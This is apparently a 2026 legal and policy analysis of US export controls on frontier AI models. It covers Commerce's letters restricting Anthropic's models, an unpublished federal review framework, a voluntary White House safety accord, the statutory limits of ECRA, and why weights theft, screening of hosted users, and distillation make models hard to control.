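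OpenAI was the next company to release a major model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on 24 June, twelve days after the letter to Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies instead of the public. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was doing so at the government's request and had shared the companies' names with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had also approved each company, which OpenAI had not expected. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" and asked for a repeatable one.

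After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the model to the public two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted." The official was legally right, because OpenAI had received no publicly known order. But the company had delayed a product for about two weeks while the government was still restricting a competitor's model.

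Unlike an export control, the staged release kept GPT-5.6 from most American customers as well as foreign ones. BIS could not have done this through a license requirement, which applies only to exports and foreign persons.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework on time but did not publish it. A White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the government did not have to "broadcast" the document just because it was unclassified. Officials presented it to leading companies on 4 August.

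Most of what is known about the framework comes from people briefed on that meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials asked for versions as close to release as possible. Several agencies share the review.

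The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them once a developer has released them. The January 2025 rule, issued by an administration with very different views of regulation, had a similar exclusion for published weights. The current exclusion may not last, since Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that the exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that most worry Washington. Some American developers of open-weight models are unhappy about the exclusion because customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

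The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, with BIS among the defendants. On 30 October the government refused to release any of it, despite having agreed in September on what it would search for, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's index of 30 withheld records, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), includes a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld this document partly under the exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

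The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of a Politico story from September. A senior official called this the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic appears to have agreed, since it did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, but the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Such a request has some of the effect of an export control, though neither company needed a license or received a public order.

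### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and give an independent committee of its board responsibility for the results. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into laws or regulations.

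Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* says the accord could still be enforced indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public promise. Cato praises the accord's flexibility but objects that it does not settle when the government may intervene in the market or which powers it may use.

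The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials and the companies set deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will implement the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will aim to have a board committee review their compliance.

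None of the four layers limits who may use a model or where. Even if Congress enacted the whole accord, the United States would have a safety law for developers but still no formal export control on models.

### The case that informal control makes a rule unnecessary

An official who wants to keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands can act far faster by letter than by rule. Lutnick's first letter took effect the evening it arrived. For a rule, several departments must accept the text, which must then pass White House review, where the global chip draft failed in March 2026.

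Letters are also easier to adjust than rules. Within 18 days, Commerce imposed a worldwide requirement, relaxed it for selected organizations and withdrew it. Commerce did not have to define a frontier model, because the letter named two products. The January 2025 rule needed a threshold for the number of computing operations used in training, and that threshold was out of date within two years.

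Companies have little incentive to fight such measures, because a developer that sues over one model still needs the government's goodwill for the next. De Mooy (2026) suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that laboratories complied in the summer because they judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying, and points out that a developer cannot meaningfully contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. By early August, about 100 organizations had access to restricted models, under criteria that the government had not published.

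Informal control also suits this administration politically. The White House can influence a release and still deny that it licenses AI. If BIS published a license requirement, it would have to defend it publicly under a president who campaigned against his predecessor's AI rules. Voluntary review also gives officials some influence over sales to Americans, which no export rule could provide.

This argument depends on a small number of cooperative companies. Five or six developers can send staff to Washington whenever an official calls, but private letters and voluntary review would work less well with 20 developers at the frontier, or with one that refused to take part and was ready to go to court. These methods also do nothing about open-weight models after release, although a published rule would have much the same trouble.

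### The case that it prepares one

The June letter led to unusually broad demands for rules. Within a week, a bipartisan group of House members asked whether Anthropic's rivals should expect similar treatment (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*). At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone. Senate Democrats called the administration's approach "unpredictable" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*).

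The companies want predictability too. Anthropic asked for "strong regulation" applied equally to all frontier developers, which is in its interest because it was the only company to receive the letter. Developers outside the August meeting complain instead that only the large companies, not their smaller competitors, have read the rules, as Stan (2026) sets out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups has asked the White House to publish the framework.

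BIS could later use some of the work on standards in a rule. After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the severity of safeguard failures. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Every developer's safeguards have flaws, so BIS could not sensibly require a license whenever someone finds one. With an agreed scale, it could require a license only for flaws above a set severity. De Mooy adds that thresholds can be public even if test methods are secret, since encryption export rules used published key lengths for decades while the government's own methods stayed classified.

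Commerce's earlier letters to chip companies often came before public restrictions. Kessler described the Anthropic controls as a stage on the way to government-wide standards, which fits that pattern.

Still, most of these critics are not calling for export licensing. The Center for American Progress wants a statute that would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors stricter federal rules, wants the public to see the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, attacks the arrangement as "de facto licensing" and presumably wants it to end. Either a law requiring safety testing before any release, at home or abroad, or a promise to send no more letters would satisfy many of them without creating a formal control in the sense used here.

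### Evidence that would tell the two apart

A forecaster would learn little from more complaints about secrecy, since they are likely whether or not a rule is coming. The significance of a second letter would depend on who received it and what it covered. A letter to one company after a dispute over one model would resemble the June episode. But if Commerce sent several developers letters with the same terms, and defined the covered models by capability instead of by name, it would in effect be testing the text of a rule.

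Stronger evidence of a coming rule on models would be a step that BIS needs to take only for a rule, such as listing it in the regulatory agenda, sending a draft to the White House for review, or asking the public for comment on a definition. Publication of the NSA's threshold, even in outline, would also suggest that a rule is coming, because companies cannot comply with a public license requirement unless they know which models it covers. None of these steps would be conclusive, since the failed chip draft of early 2026 also reached White House review.

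The leading developers have so far gone along with the reviews. If one refused and Commerce responded with a letter that withstood any legal challenge, officials would have less need for a rule. If a court struck the letter down because BIS had used the wrong procedure, Commerce would have to either publish a rule or give up the restriction. If the court instead ruled that the statute does not cover hosted access at all, a new BIS rule would not solve the problem, and Congress would have to change the law.

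As of December 2026, informal control looks more like a replacement for public standards than a step toward them. In the five months after Kessler predicted such standards, the administration kept its framework secret, even during a lawsuit, and made its most prominent AI safety measure a voluntary accord. In November BIS repealed the weights control without replacing it. The same administration will be in office at both forecast deadlines.

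But that preference could change quickly. On 2 June the president signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. On 12 June, after one report about one model, his commerce secretary imposed a worldwide license requirement.

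## Whether the law lets Commerce control models and access to them

Commerce can require a license for a frontier model only if four legal conditions are met. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) must cover the model. The developer's activity, whether sending the weights abroad or answering a foreign user's prompts, must count as an export. Commerce must use a power that fits the restriction, and the restriction must be constitutional. A control on sending closed weights to China meets these conditions fairly easily. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic clearly met few of them, and no court has ruled on it.

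### Whether weights are "technology"

ECRA covers commodities, software and technology. Mayer Brown's note on Mondaq explains that the statute defines technology as information "necessary" for the development, production or use of another item, while the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) use the word "required". Weights are plainly information, but it is less obvious what item they are necessary for. One answer is the software that runs a model, which nobody can use without them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed weights as technology in January 2025, but its rule did not address whether a whole model is technology too. The EAR's definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so its drafters did not have AI in mind.

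Lawyers who doubt much of the June letter still accept this first step for weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says weights fit export control law most cleanly because they are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving someone the weights probably releases technology. A rule that named weights on the control list would strengthen the case, since courts rarely second-guess what an agency puts on a national security list.

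In the June letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license for the "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" but did not name the weights. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology. Lutnick did not identify any other item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could also satisfy the definition by treating some of a model's outputs as technology. If Fable 5 wrote attack code for a foreign user, the code might be information necessary to develop hacking software that the EAR already controls. Anthropic would have sent the code to the user, so there would be little doubt that it was exported. But this theory covers only dangerous outputs, not, for example, a lease summary written for a Canadian. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to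 show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous outputs, which the two sides disputed in June.

### Sending weights abroad, or showing them to foreign staff

Commerce's authority is easiest to establish when weights are sent out of the country. ECRA defines an export to include transmitting an item out of the United States in any manner, so copying a weights file to a server in Singapore qualifies even if the American developer owns the server. Cloud companies have long relied on a favorable advisory opinion by BIS (2009), but even there the bureau wrote that a provider makes an export if it transmits controlled software or technology to a user.

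Inside the United States, whether a laboratory needs a license to share model weights with foreign staff depends on how BIS classifies the weights. The deemed export rule covers the release of technology and source code to a foreign person but expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. If weights are technology, a laboratory may need a license before a foreign researcher can work with them. If they are software, the laboratory could argue that it needs no license because weights, which machines run and people cannot read, resemble object code. BIS avoided the problem in 2025 by choosing the technology category and exempting most permanent employees, and a new rule could do the same.

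### Whether hosted access is an export

BIS explained in three advisory opinions why it did not treat the use of cloud services as an export.

The 2009 opinion concerned customers who rent computing power to run their own programs. BIS concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. If the customer exported data produced on the rented machines, the provider was not the exporter.

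BIS repeated this reasoning in a January 2011 opinion quoted by BSA, a software industry group. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), BIS also concluded that cloud providers did not need deemed export licenses for their foreign IT administrators.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) comes closest to the case of a hosted model. A company wanted to let foreign customers use finished applications on an American server without downloading them. BIS replied that the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so no software is exported. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 and receives an answer does much the same. The company's applications included controlled encryption software, and BIS found no basis for a license requirement even if some of the users were foreign governments.

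Commerce can point to two gaps in these opinions. First, BIS added in 2014 that there "may be export of technology" in such a case, without saying when. That caveat matters because Commerce classifies weights as technology, not software. But the weights stay on the server, so the user can receive technology only through the model's answer, and most answers contain none that the EAR controls. Second, BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations, and an agency may change its interpretation of its own rules. Still, companies relied on the opinions in building their businesses, and all three opinions remained on the BIS website when Lutnick took the opposite position.

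The EAR's treatment of "release" is another difficulty for Commerce. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology. Briefly seeing an item does not necessarily reveal its technology, and neither does merely being able to access it. A Fable 5 user does not see the model's weights, architecture, or source code.

Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of this. If enough queries can extract much of what a model can do, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the model. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering, which can recover source code from object code with difficulty, yet the EAR excludes object code from deemed exports. The comparison is imperfect because the EAR has no such explicit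 exclusion for access to a model. But distillation takes a very large number of queries, so it would justify a limit on bulk use better than a ban on a single question from a Canadian lawyer.

BIS has one power over services that does not depend on an export. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, as BIS described it in 2009, an American needs a license to provide a service that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowing includes being aware that this is highly probable. The rule could stop a developer from serving a customer it has good reason to believe is a foreign weapons laboratory. It could not support a general ban on foreign users, because the developer has no such knowledge about most of them.

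### What the November chip rule adds

In November 2026 BIS began to regulate remote use of chips, which seems at first to undo the 2009 opinion. The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a license to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a foreign data center that provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries. TPP, or total processing performance, is the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. National Law Review (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed the threshold.

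The rule still regulates how an item is used after it leaves the United States. BIS also treats a later change of use as a transfer within the foreign country. A data center in Malaysia that already has the chips may therefore need a license before it starts renting them to a Chinese company. Chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so the rule does not cover computing power rented from an American data center.

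Even so, several law firms doubt that BIS has the authority for all of it. According to WilmerHale, the rule appears to regulate the service of providing computing power as well as the chips, which would be a large exception to the 2009 guidance. The firm also points out that BIS gave existing data centers with significant Chinese business 90 days to get a license without identifying the prohibition that the license would lift. BIS also maintains that since 2023 its rules have covered chips in a foreign data center whose main remote user is Chinese. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements "contestable". Whether or not those claims survive a challenge, they show that BIS is now willing to read older rules broadly to cover remote use.

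BIS could use the same structure for models whose weights leave the country. If an American developer copies its weights to a data center in Singapore and serves customers from there, it has exported the weights. BIS could put weights back on the control list and require a license to send them to any foreign data center that serves Chinese companies. If the developer served the same customers from Virginia, neither the chips nor the weights would have left the country, and BIS would again have to argue that the model's answer is itself an export.

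### The Remote Access Security Act

In mid-January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would extend BIS's power under ECRA to remote access. It had not become law by mid-November. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

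The bill is awkward for Commerce because it suggests that BIS lacks this power today. Rozenshtein writes that the House felt the law was needed because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreign use of American online software, and Mayer Brown reads the bill the same way. Courts usually give little weight to bills that have not passed, since Congress may be clarifying a power that an agency already has, and a vote by one chamber changes no law. It is more damaging that BIS itself had advocated for the bill, as WilmerHale reports, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the statute. An opponent could cite this in court if BIS issued a rule claiming the same power without the bill.

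A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a federal system for approving AI models would need new legislation, partly because of this doctrine. That conclusion does not address export controls, where Congress has already given Commerce broad powers. But requiring a license for every foreign user of the leading models would look much more like such an approval system than a control on exporting files would.

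Even if the bill passed, it would be a poor basis for a control that also covers users in Canada or Germany, because Congress has described its purpose as restricting access by "foreign adversaries". BIS would also have to bring the models clearly under the EAR, since the bill concerns access to items already subject to it.

### Whether Commerce chose the right power

Commerce needs statutory authority to require a license. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 cited no statute for its model review, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that courts would quickly have blocked a mandatory review. Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions, but they fit the restriction poorly.

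Lutnick based the letter partly on section 744.22 of the EAR. This section lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specified exports when there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, Lutnick wrote that officials feared such use or diversion. He did not explain which intelligence uses he had in mind. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the section against every foreign person.

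Commerce could answer that diversion often runs through third countries, so only a worldwide requirement would close off that route. A Chinese intelligence service is unlikely to open an account in its own name, but it could use a front company in Canada or a stolen login from Germany. The argument is reasonable for weights, because even a single diverted copy cannot be recovered. It is weaker for hosted access, which the developer can monitor and cut off, and weaker still for Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company knows by name.

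Lutnick's other authority was section 4817 of ECRA, which concerns emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as telling a person that a license is required, so a private letter is an acceptable form. But the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. Four House members, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had completed that process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it.

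Kessler testified in July that such letters need no interagency review. That may be correct for a letter under section 744.22, but it does not explain how Commerce could use section 4817 for a technology that no interagency process is known to have identified.

A published rule could avoid both provisions. BIS has general authority under ECRA to put items on the Commerce Control List for national security reasons, and it can apply an entry to any destination. It used this authority to create the weights entry in January 2025. If officials wanted to act before settling on a permanent entry, they could use the temporary code 0Y521, which Mayer Brown suggests for AI models once the government has worked out which technical features concern it. Publishing the rule would let every developer see the threshold. A listing determines which items need a license but does not change what counts as an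 export, so it would work for weights but would not solve the problem of hosted access.

Emergency powers are better suited to restricting services. Once the president has declared a national emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions, lets him block dealings in which a foreign national has an interest. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services. A similar ban on providing frontier models to Chinese companies would not depend on treating a model's answers as exports.

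But IEEPA, unlike ECRA, has an exemption, the Berman Amendment, that bars the president from using it to regulate trade in "informational materials", including publications, films and artworks. A model's answers are mostly text and images, so a challenger would have a serious argument that the exemption protects them. The government could not easily rely on President Trump's 2019 emergency order on information technology either. Harvard Law Review notes that the order was meant to control imports and requires a finding about particular foreign adversaries. Courts could also review a rule under IEEPA in the ordinary way, which they cannot do for most rules under ECRA.

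### Why these controls are hard to challenge

ECRA exempts most of Commerce's actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. Congress treated export controls similarly under earlier statutes, because advance notice would let companies ship goods before a control took effect and because the reasons for controls are often secret. Because of this exemption, BIS can issue interim final rules and choose whether to ask for comments afterwards. The exemption does not remove the public notice requirement in section 4817, which comes from ECRA itself.

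The exemption also prevents companies from challenging a rule under ECRA on the usual grounds, which are that the rule is arbitrary or that the agency ignored evidence or failed to explain itself. A company can still argue that the rule is unconstitutional or that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers, though courts accept the second argument only in extreme cases. It can also break the rule and defend itself in the penalty case that follows, but few companies would do so given the size of the penalties.

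A weak factual case for a control on weights would therefore probably not lead a court to strike it down. A challenger would have a better chance arguing that hosted access is not an export, because that argument concerns the limits of the statute. The challenger would still have to show a clear violation, not just that its reading of the statute was better.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

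The only known lawsuit over the June letter ended before a court decided these questions. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, built its product on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, and Anthropic was not a party to the case. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that the company asked the judge to set aside the directive and planned to seek a preliminary order against enforcement.

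Legion argued that the directive exceeded the government's authority under ECRA and other statutes. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion also claimed that no existing export classification covered access to a cloud-hosted model. That argument was probably not enough on its own, because BIS can require a license by letter for items that have no list entry. The stronger objection was that no export had taken place. Legion also raised the exemption for informational materials, which would have helped it only if the government had relied on IEEPA.

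Commerce withdrew the license requirement a week after Legion sued. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No judge ruled on whether hosted access is an export or on whether ECRA's exemption would have blocked the suit.

Commerce withdrew the requirement without conceding that it lacked the authority to impose it. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk of diversion and announced that a license was "no longer required". Officials can therefore make the same legal claim in another letter. If they withdraw that letter within weeks too, a court may again have no time to decide. A published rule would last longer and affect more companies, so it would be much more likely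 to lead to a court decision.

### Code as speech and the exclusion for published material

The main constitutional objection to controlling models comes from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics graduate student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. The government treated encryption software as a munition and required a license. Bernstein argued that he could not teach his work or discuss it at conferences, and that requiring a license to publish was a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens.

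A federal district court agreed in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, because the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection, including no adequate access to a court. But the panel limited its reasoning to source code, which programmers read and use to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher explain that the panel did not extend this protection to object code and that the case never produced a binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its encryption rules before a final ruling.

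*Junger v. Daley* did produce a limited precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate. It also recognized that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, and that national security can justify some regulation of those functions. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid, because the government had changed them.

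Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. No one can learn an idea by reading a trillion numbers the way a programmer can by reading Snuffle. Mark and Scher, who favor restrictions on dangerous models, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. A court could disagree, since researchers publish weights so that others can study them and check their results. But that argument is mainly about publication, so it hardly helps a company that keeps its weights secret and wants to sell a copy to a Chinese customer.

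The EAR already avoid most of this conflict by excluding published material. Under section 734.7, the regulations generally stop applying to unclassified technology and software once someone has made them public without restricting further distribution. This is why the January 2025 rule did not cover open-weight models. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have used the exclusion for Fable 5 because the model was widely available. This seems doubtful, because the public could use Fable 5 but nobody outside the company could download it or pass it on.

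BIS wrote the exclusion and can narrow it. The EAR already contain special conditions for some published encryption software, so BIS could also write an exception for the weights of very capable models. A developer would then need permission to publish such a model, and a challenge to that requirement would resemble Bernstein's case much more closely than a dispute over a sale would. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for open release if it has enough procedural safeguards. A license requirement under ECRA would be harder to defend because the statute excludes ordinary court review, and the panel in Bernstein's case objected, among other things, to the lack of that safeguard.

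A ban on hosted access also raises free speech questions. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text people create with a language model. Foreign citizens outside the United States generally cannot claim that protection, but American developers and their American customers can. The June letter in effect cut off both. A rule limited to identified Chinese companies would avoid most of this problem.

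### Which designs would stand

The table gives a judgment on seven designs, assuming that BIS acts by published rule under ECRA as it stands in December 2026.

| What would need a license | Legal footing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sending closed weights to China and other arms-embargoed countries | Firm | No court has confirmed that weights are technology |
| Sending closed weights to any country | Firm | Breadth is a policy problem more than a legal one |
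| Giving foreign staff in the United States access to the weights | Fairly firm | Fails if weights count as object code |
| Sending weights to foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies | Plausible | Relies on the same reading of the law as the disputed chip rule |
| Use by Chinese companies of models hosted in the United States | Weak | Probably not an export without a new statute |
| Use by any foreign person of models hosted in the United States | Very weak | Probably not an export, and far broader than the stated threat |
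| Publishing open weights | Weak | Requires a change to the exclusion for published material and invites a First Amendment challenge |

The Remote Access Security Act would most strengthen the legal basis for controlling Chinese companies' use of hosted models, which could go from weak to fairly firm. It would add little to the legal basis for controlling model weights, which BIS already has enough authority to control.

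Officials who want a formal control by the end of 2027 or 2028 therefore do not have to wait for Congress if they control only closed weights. They could restore a version of the 2025 entry, limit it to arms-embargoed countries, and expect it to survive. A rule as broad as the June letter would face much greater legal obstacles.

Even a legally doubtful rule could count as a formal control, because the forecast requires only a single day in force. The rule would bind companies from its compliance date until a judge suspended it or Commerce withdrew it. A challenger would first have to overcome ECRA's limits on court review, and the developers with the most at stake have so far preferred to negotiate. Legal risk may still discourage officials from writing a broad rule, because if they lost in court, they would lose both the rule and the ability to threaten companies with another letter.

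## Why AI models are hard to control as exports

A license requirement restrains American AI developers, who will apply for licenses or fear the penalty for not having one, but it does not restrain many of the people who want their models. A model's abilities can leave the United States in three ways, and a rule that blocks one leaves the others open. Someone can copy the weights abroad, with or without the developer's consent. Foreign users can work with the model over the internet while the weights stay in the country. A rival can also distill the model by training its own on the model's answers.

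### Copying a file and shipping a chip

Developers do not publish the size of their frontier models, so this example assumes a model with 2 trillion parameters at one byte each. The file would be 2 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection, which is ordinary in a data center, could transfer it in about 27 minutes. It would also fit on a drive the size of a wallet.

Advanced chips are much easier to track than AI models. Few companies make the chips, buyers wait months for them, and each shipment has a weight, serial numbers and a customs form. A smuggler who diverts 1,000 chips gets only those chips, and an inspector who visits the data center that ordered them can see that they are missing. Someone who copies a model can make any number of further copies while the developer still has the original, and no inspection can establish that nobody has kept one.

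The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried to use its control over chip exports to gain some control over model weights. According to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, the rule that opened case-by-case review of chip sales to China also requires cloud companies that receive the chips to promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them. If a company breaks this promise, BIS can block further chip sales to it but cannot recover the weights.

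### Theft by foreign states

A foreign intelligence service stealing model weights would ignore any license requirement. Theft is already a serious crime, so making it an export violation as well would add little deterrence. Preventing it depends mainly on the developer's security.

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a 2024 report that the security company's chief executive wrote with the think tank RAND. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a laboratory's weights and defines five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to stop well-resourced states. A later RAND report took the same approach to algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training work better, and identified 44 ways to steal them. RAND's researchers think most frontier developers may already take the measures that the lower levels require, which leaves the upper levels, where the measures must defend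 against states. A thief who steals training methods can use them to build a new model, which an export control on weights would not cover.

One effective defense is to cap how fast data can leave, which the January 2025 rule would have required of data centers abroad. A cap is harder to apply at the developer's own sites, where researchers move weights between machines every day.

Anthropic decided in the autumn of 2026 that its security was not good enough for its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a November essay that the company had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, primarily to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He added that no incident had prompted the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports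 that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and replaced some outside software with its own. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original start date, but also that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay was therefore probably real, and it suggests that at least one leading developer does not consider the theft of its weights a remote danger.

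An export rule could indirectly improve the security of model weights by making it a condition of permission to send them abroad. But a developer that keeps its weights in Virginia exports nothing, so only a domestic security law would cover it, even though a thief might well choose the Virginia site.

### Screening the users of a hosted model

With hosted access, the provider sees every request and can refuse it. To refuse the right ones, it has to know who is asking.

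The June 2026 letter posed the hardest version of this problem because it covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An online service typically knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which shows citizenship. A French engineer in Boston and an American colleague may share a network and a company account. Even a passport scan would not settle the matter, because the export regulations do not count permanent residents or recognized refugees as foreign persons. A Mexican citizen with a green card could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but Anthropic would have needed to see the green card. Anthropic might have built a system for such checks in several months, but it had only a Friday evening to comply, so it shut off access for everyone.

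Controls are harder to apply when a provider's customers are businesses, because the provider would have to rely on them to screen their own users, and they would have to rely on their customers in turn. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to determine the nationality of their AI users. The law firm's full note, on Mondaq, also lists contractors, affiliates, internal tools that call the model in the background, and outside platforms that pass requests along. Some software switches automatically to the newest model, so a company could start using a controlled model without deciding to.

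Automated agents add more steps between a model and the person using it. An American bank's agent may call a model thousands of times overnight to complete a task that someone in the bank's Singapore office submitted. The agent has no nationality, so the bank would have to identify the person behind each task and attach that information to every call.

A rule limited to Chinese companies would depend on customers' location and ownership rather than their nationality. Honest customers can provide this information fairly easily, and Anthropic already refuses commercial access to companies in China and their subsidiaries elsewhere, but dishonest customers are harder to screen. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September report on abuse of its models, describes a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts used by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, most of which appeared to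 be in Singapore and Japan. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, set up a shell company that had no visible link to it and resold access to American models. Criminals also stole a legitimate company's access key and used it for about three weeks.

Sometimes even the user does not know which model is answering. Anthropic found that Moonshot was silently forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. One of these customers, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, had asked what looked like Moonshot's Kimi model to analyze footage of one person taken by surveillance cameras in Chengdu. A probable military user thus used an American model for surveillance without trying to obtain it.

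Under a license requirement, a provider could be penalized for every fake account it failed to detect, because BIS can fine an exporter for an unlicensed export that the exporter did not know it was making. A rule on hosted access could prevent this by protecting providers that had made reasonable checks.

### Distillation

Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when rivals do it without permission. The most valuable material for distillation is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, because a student model can learn the method from it as well as the result.

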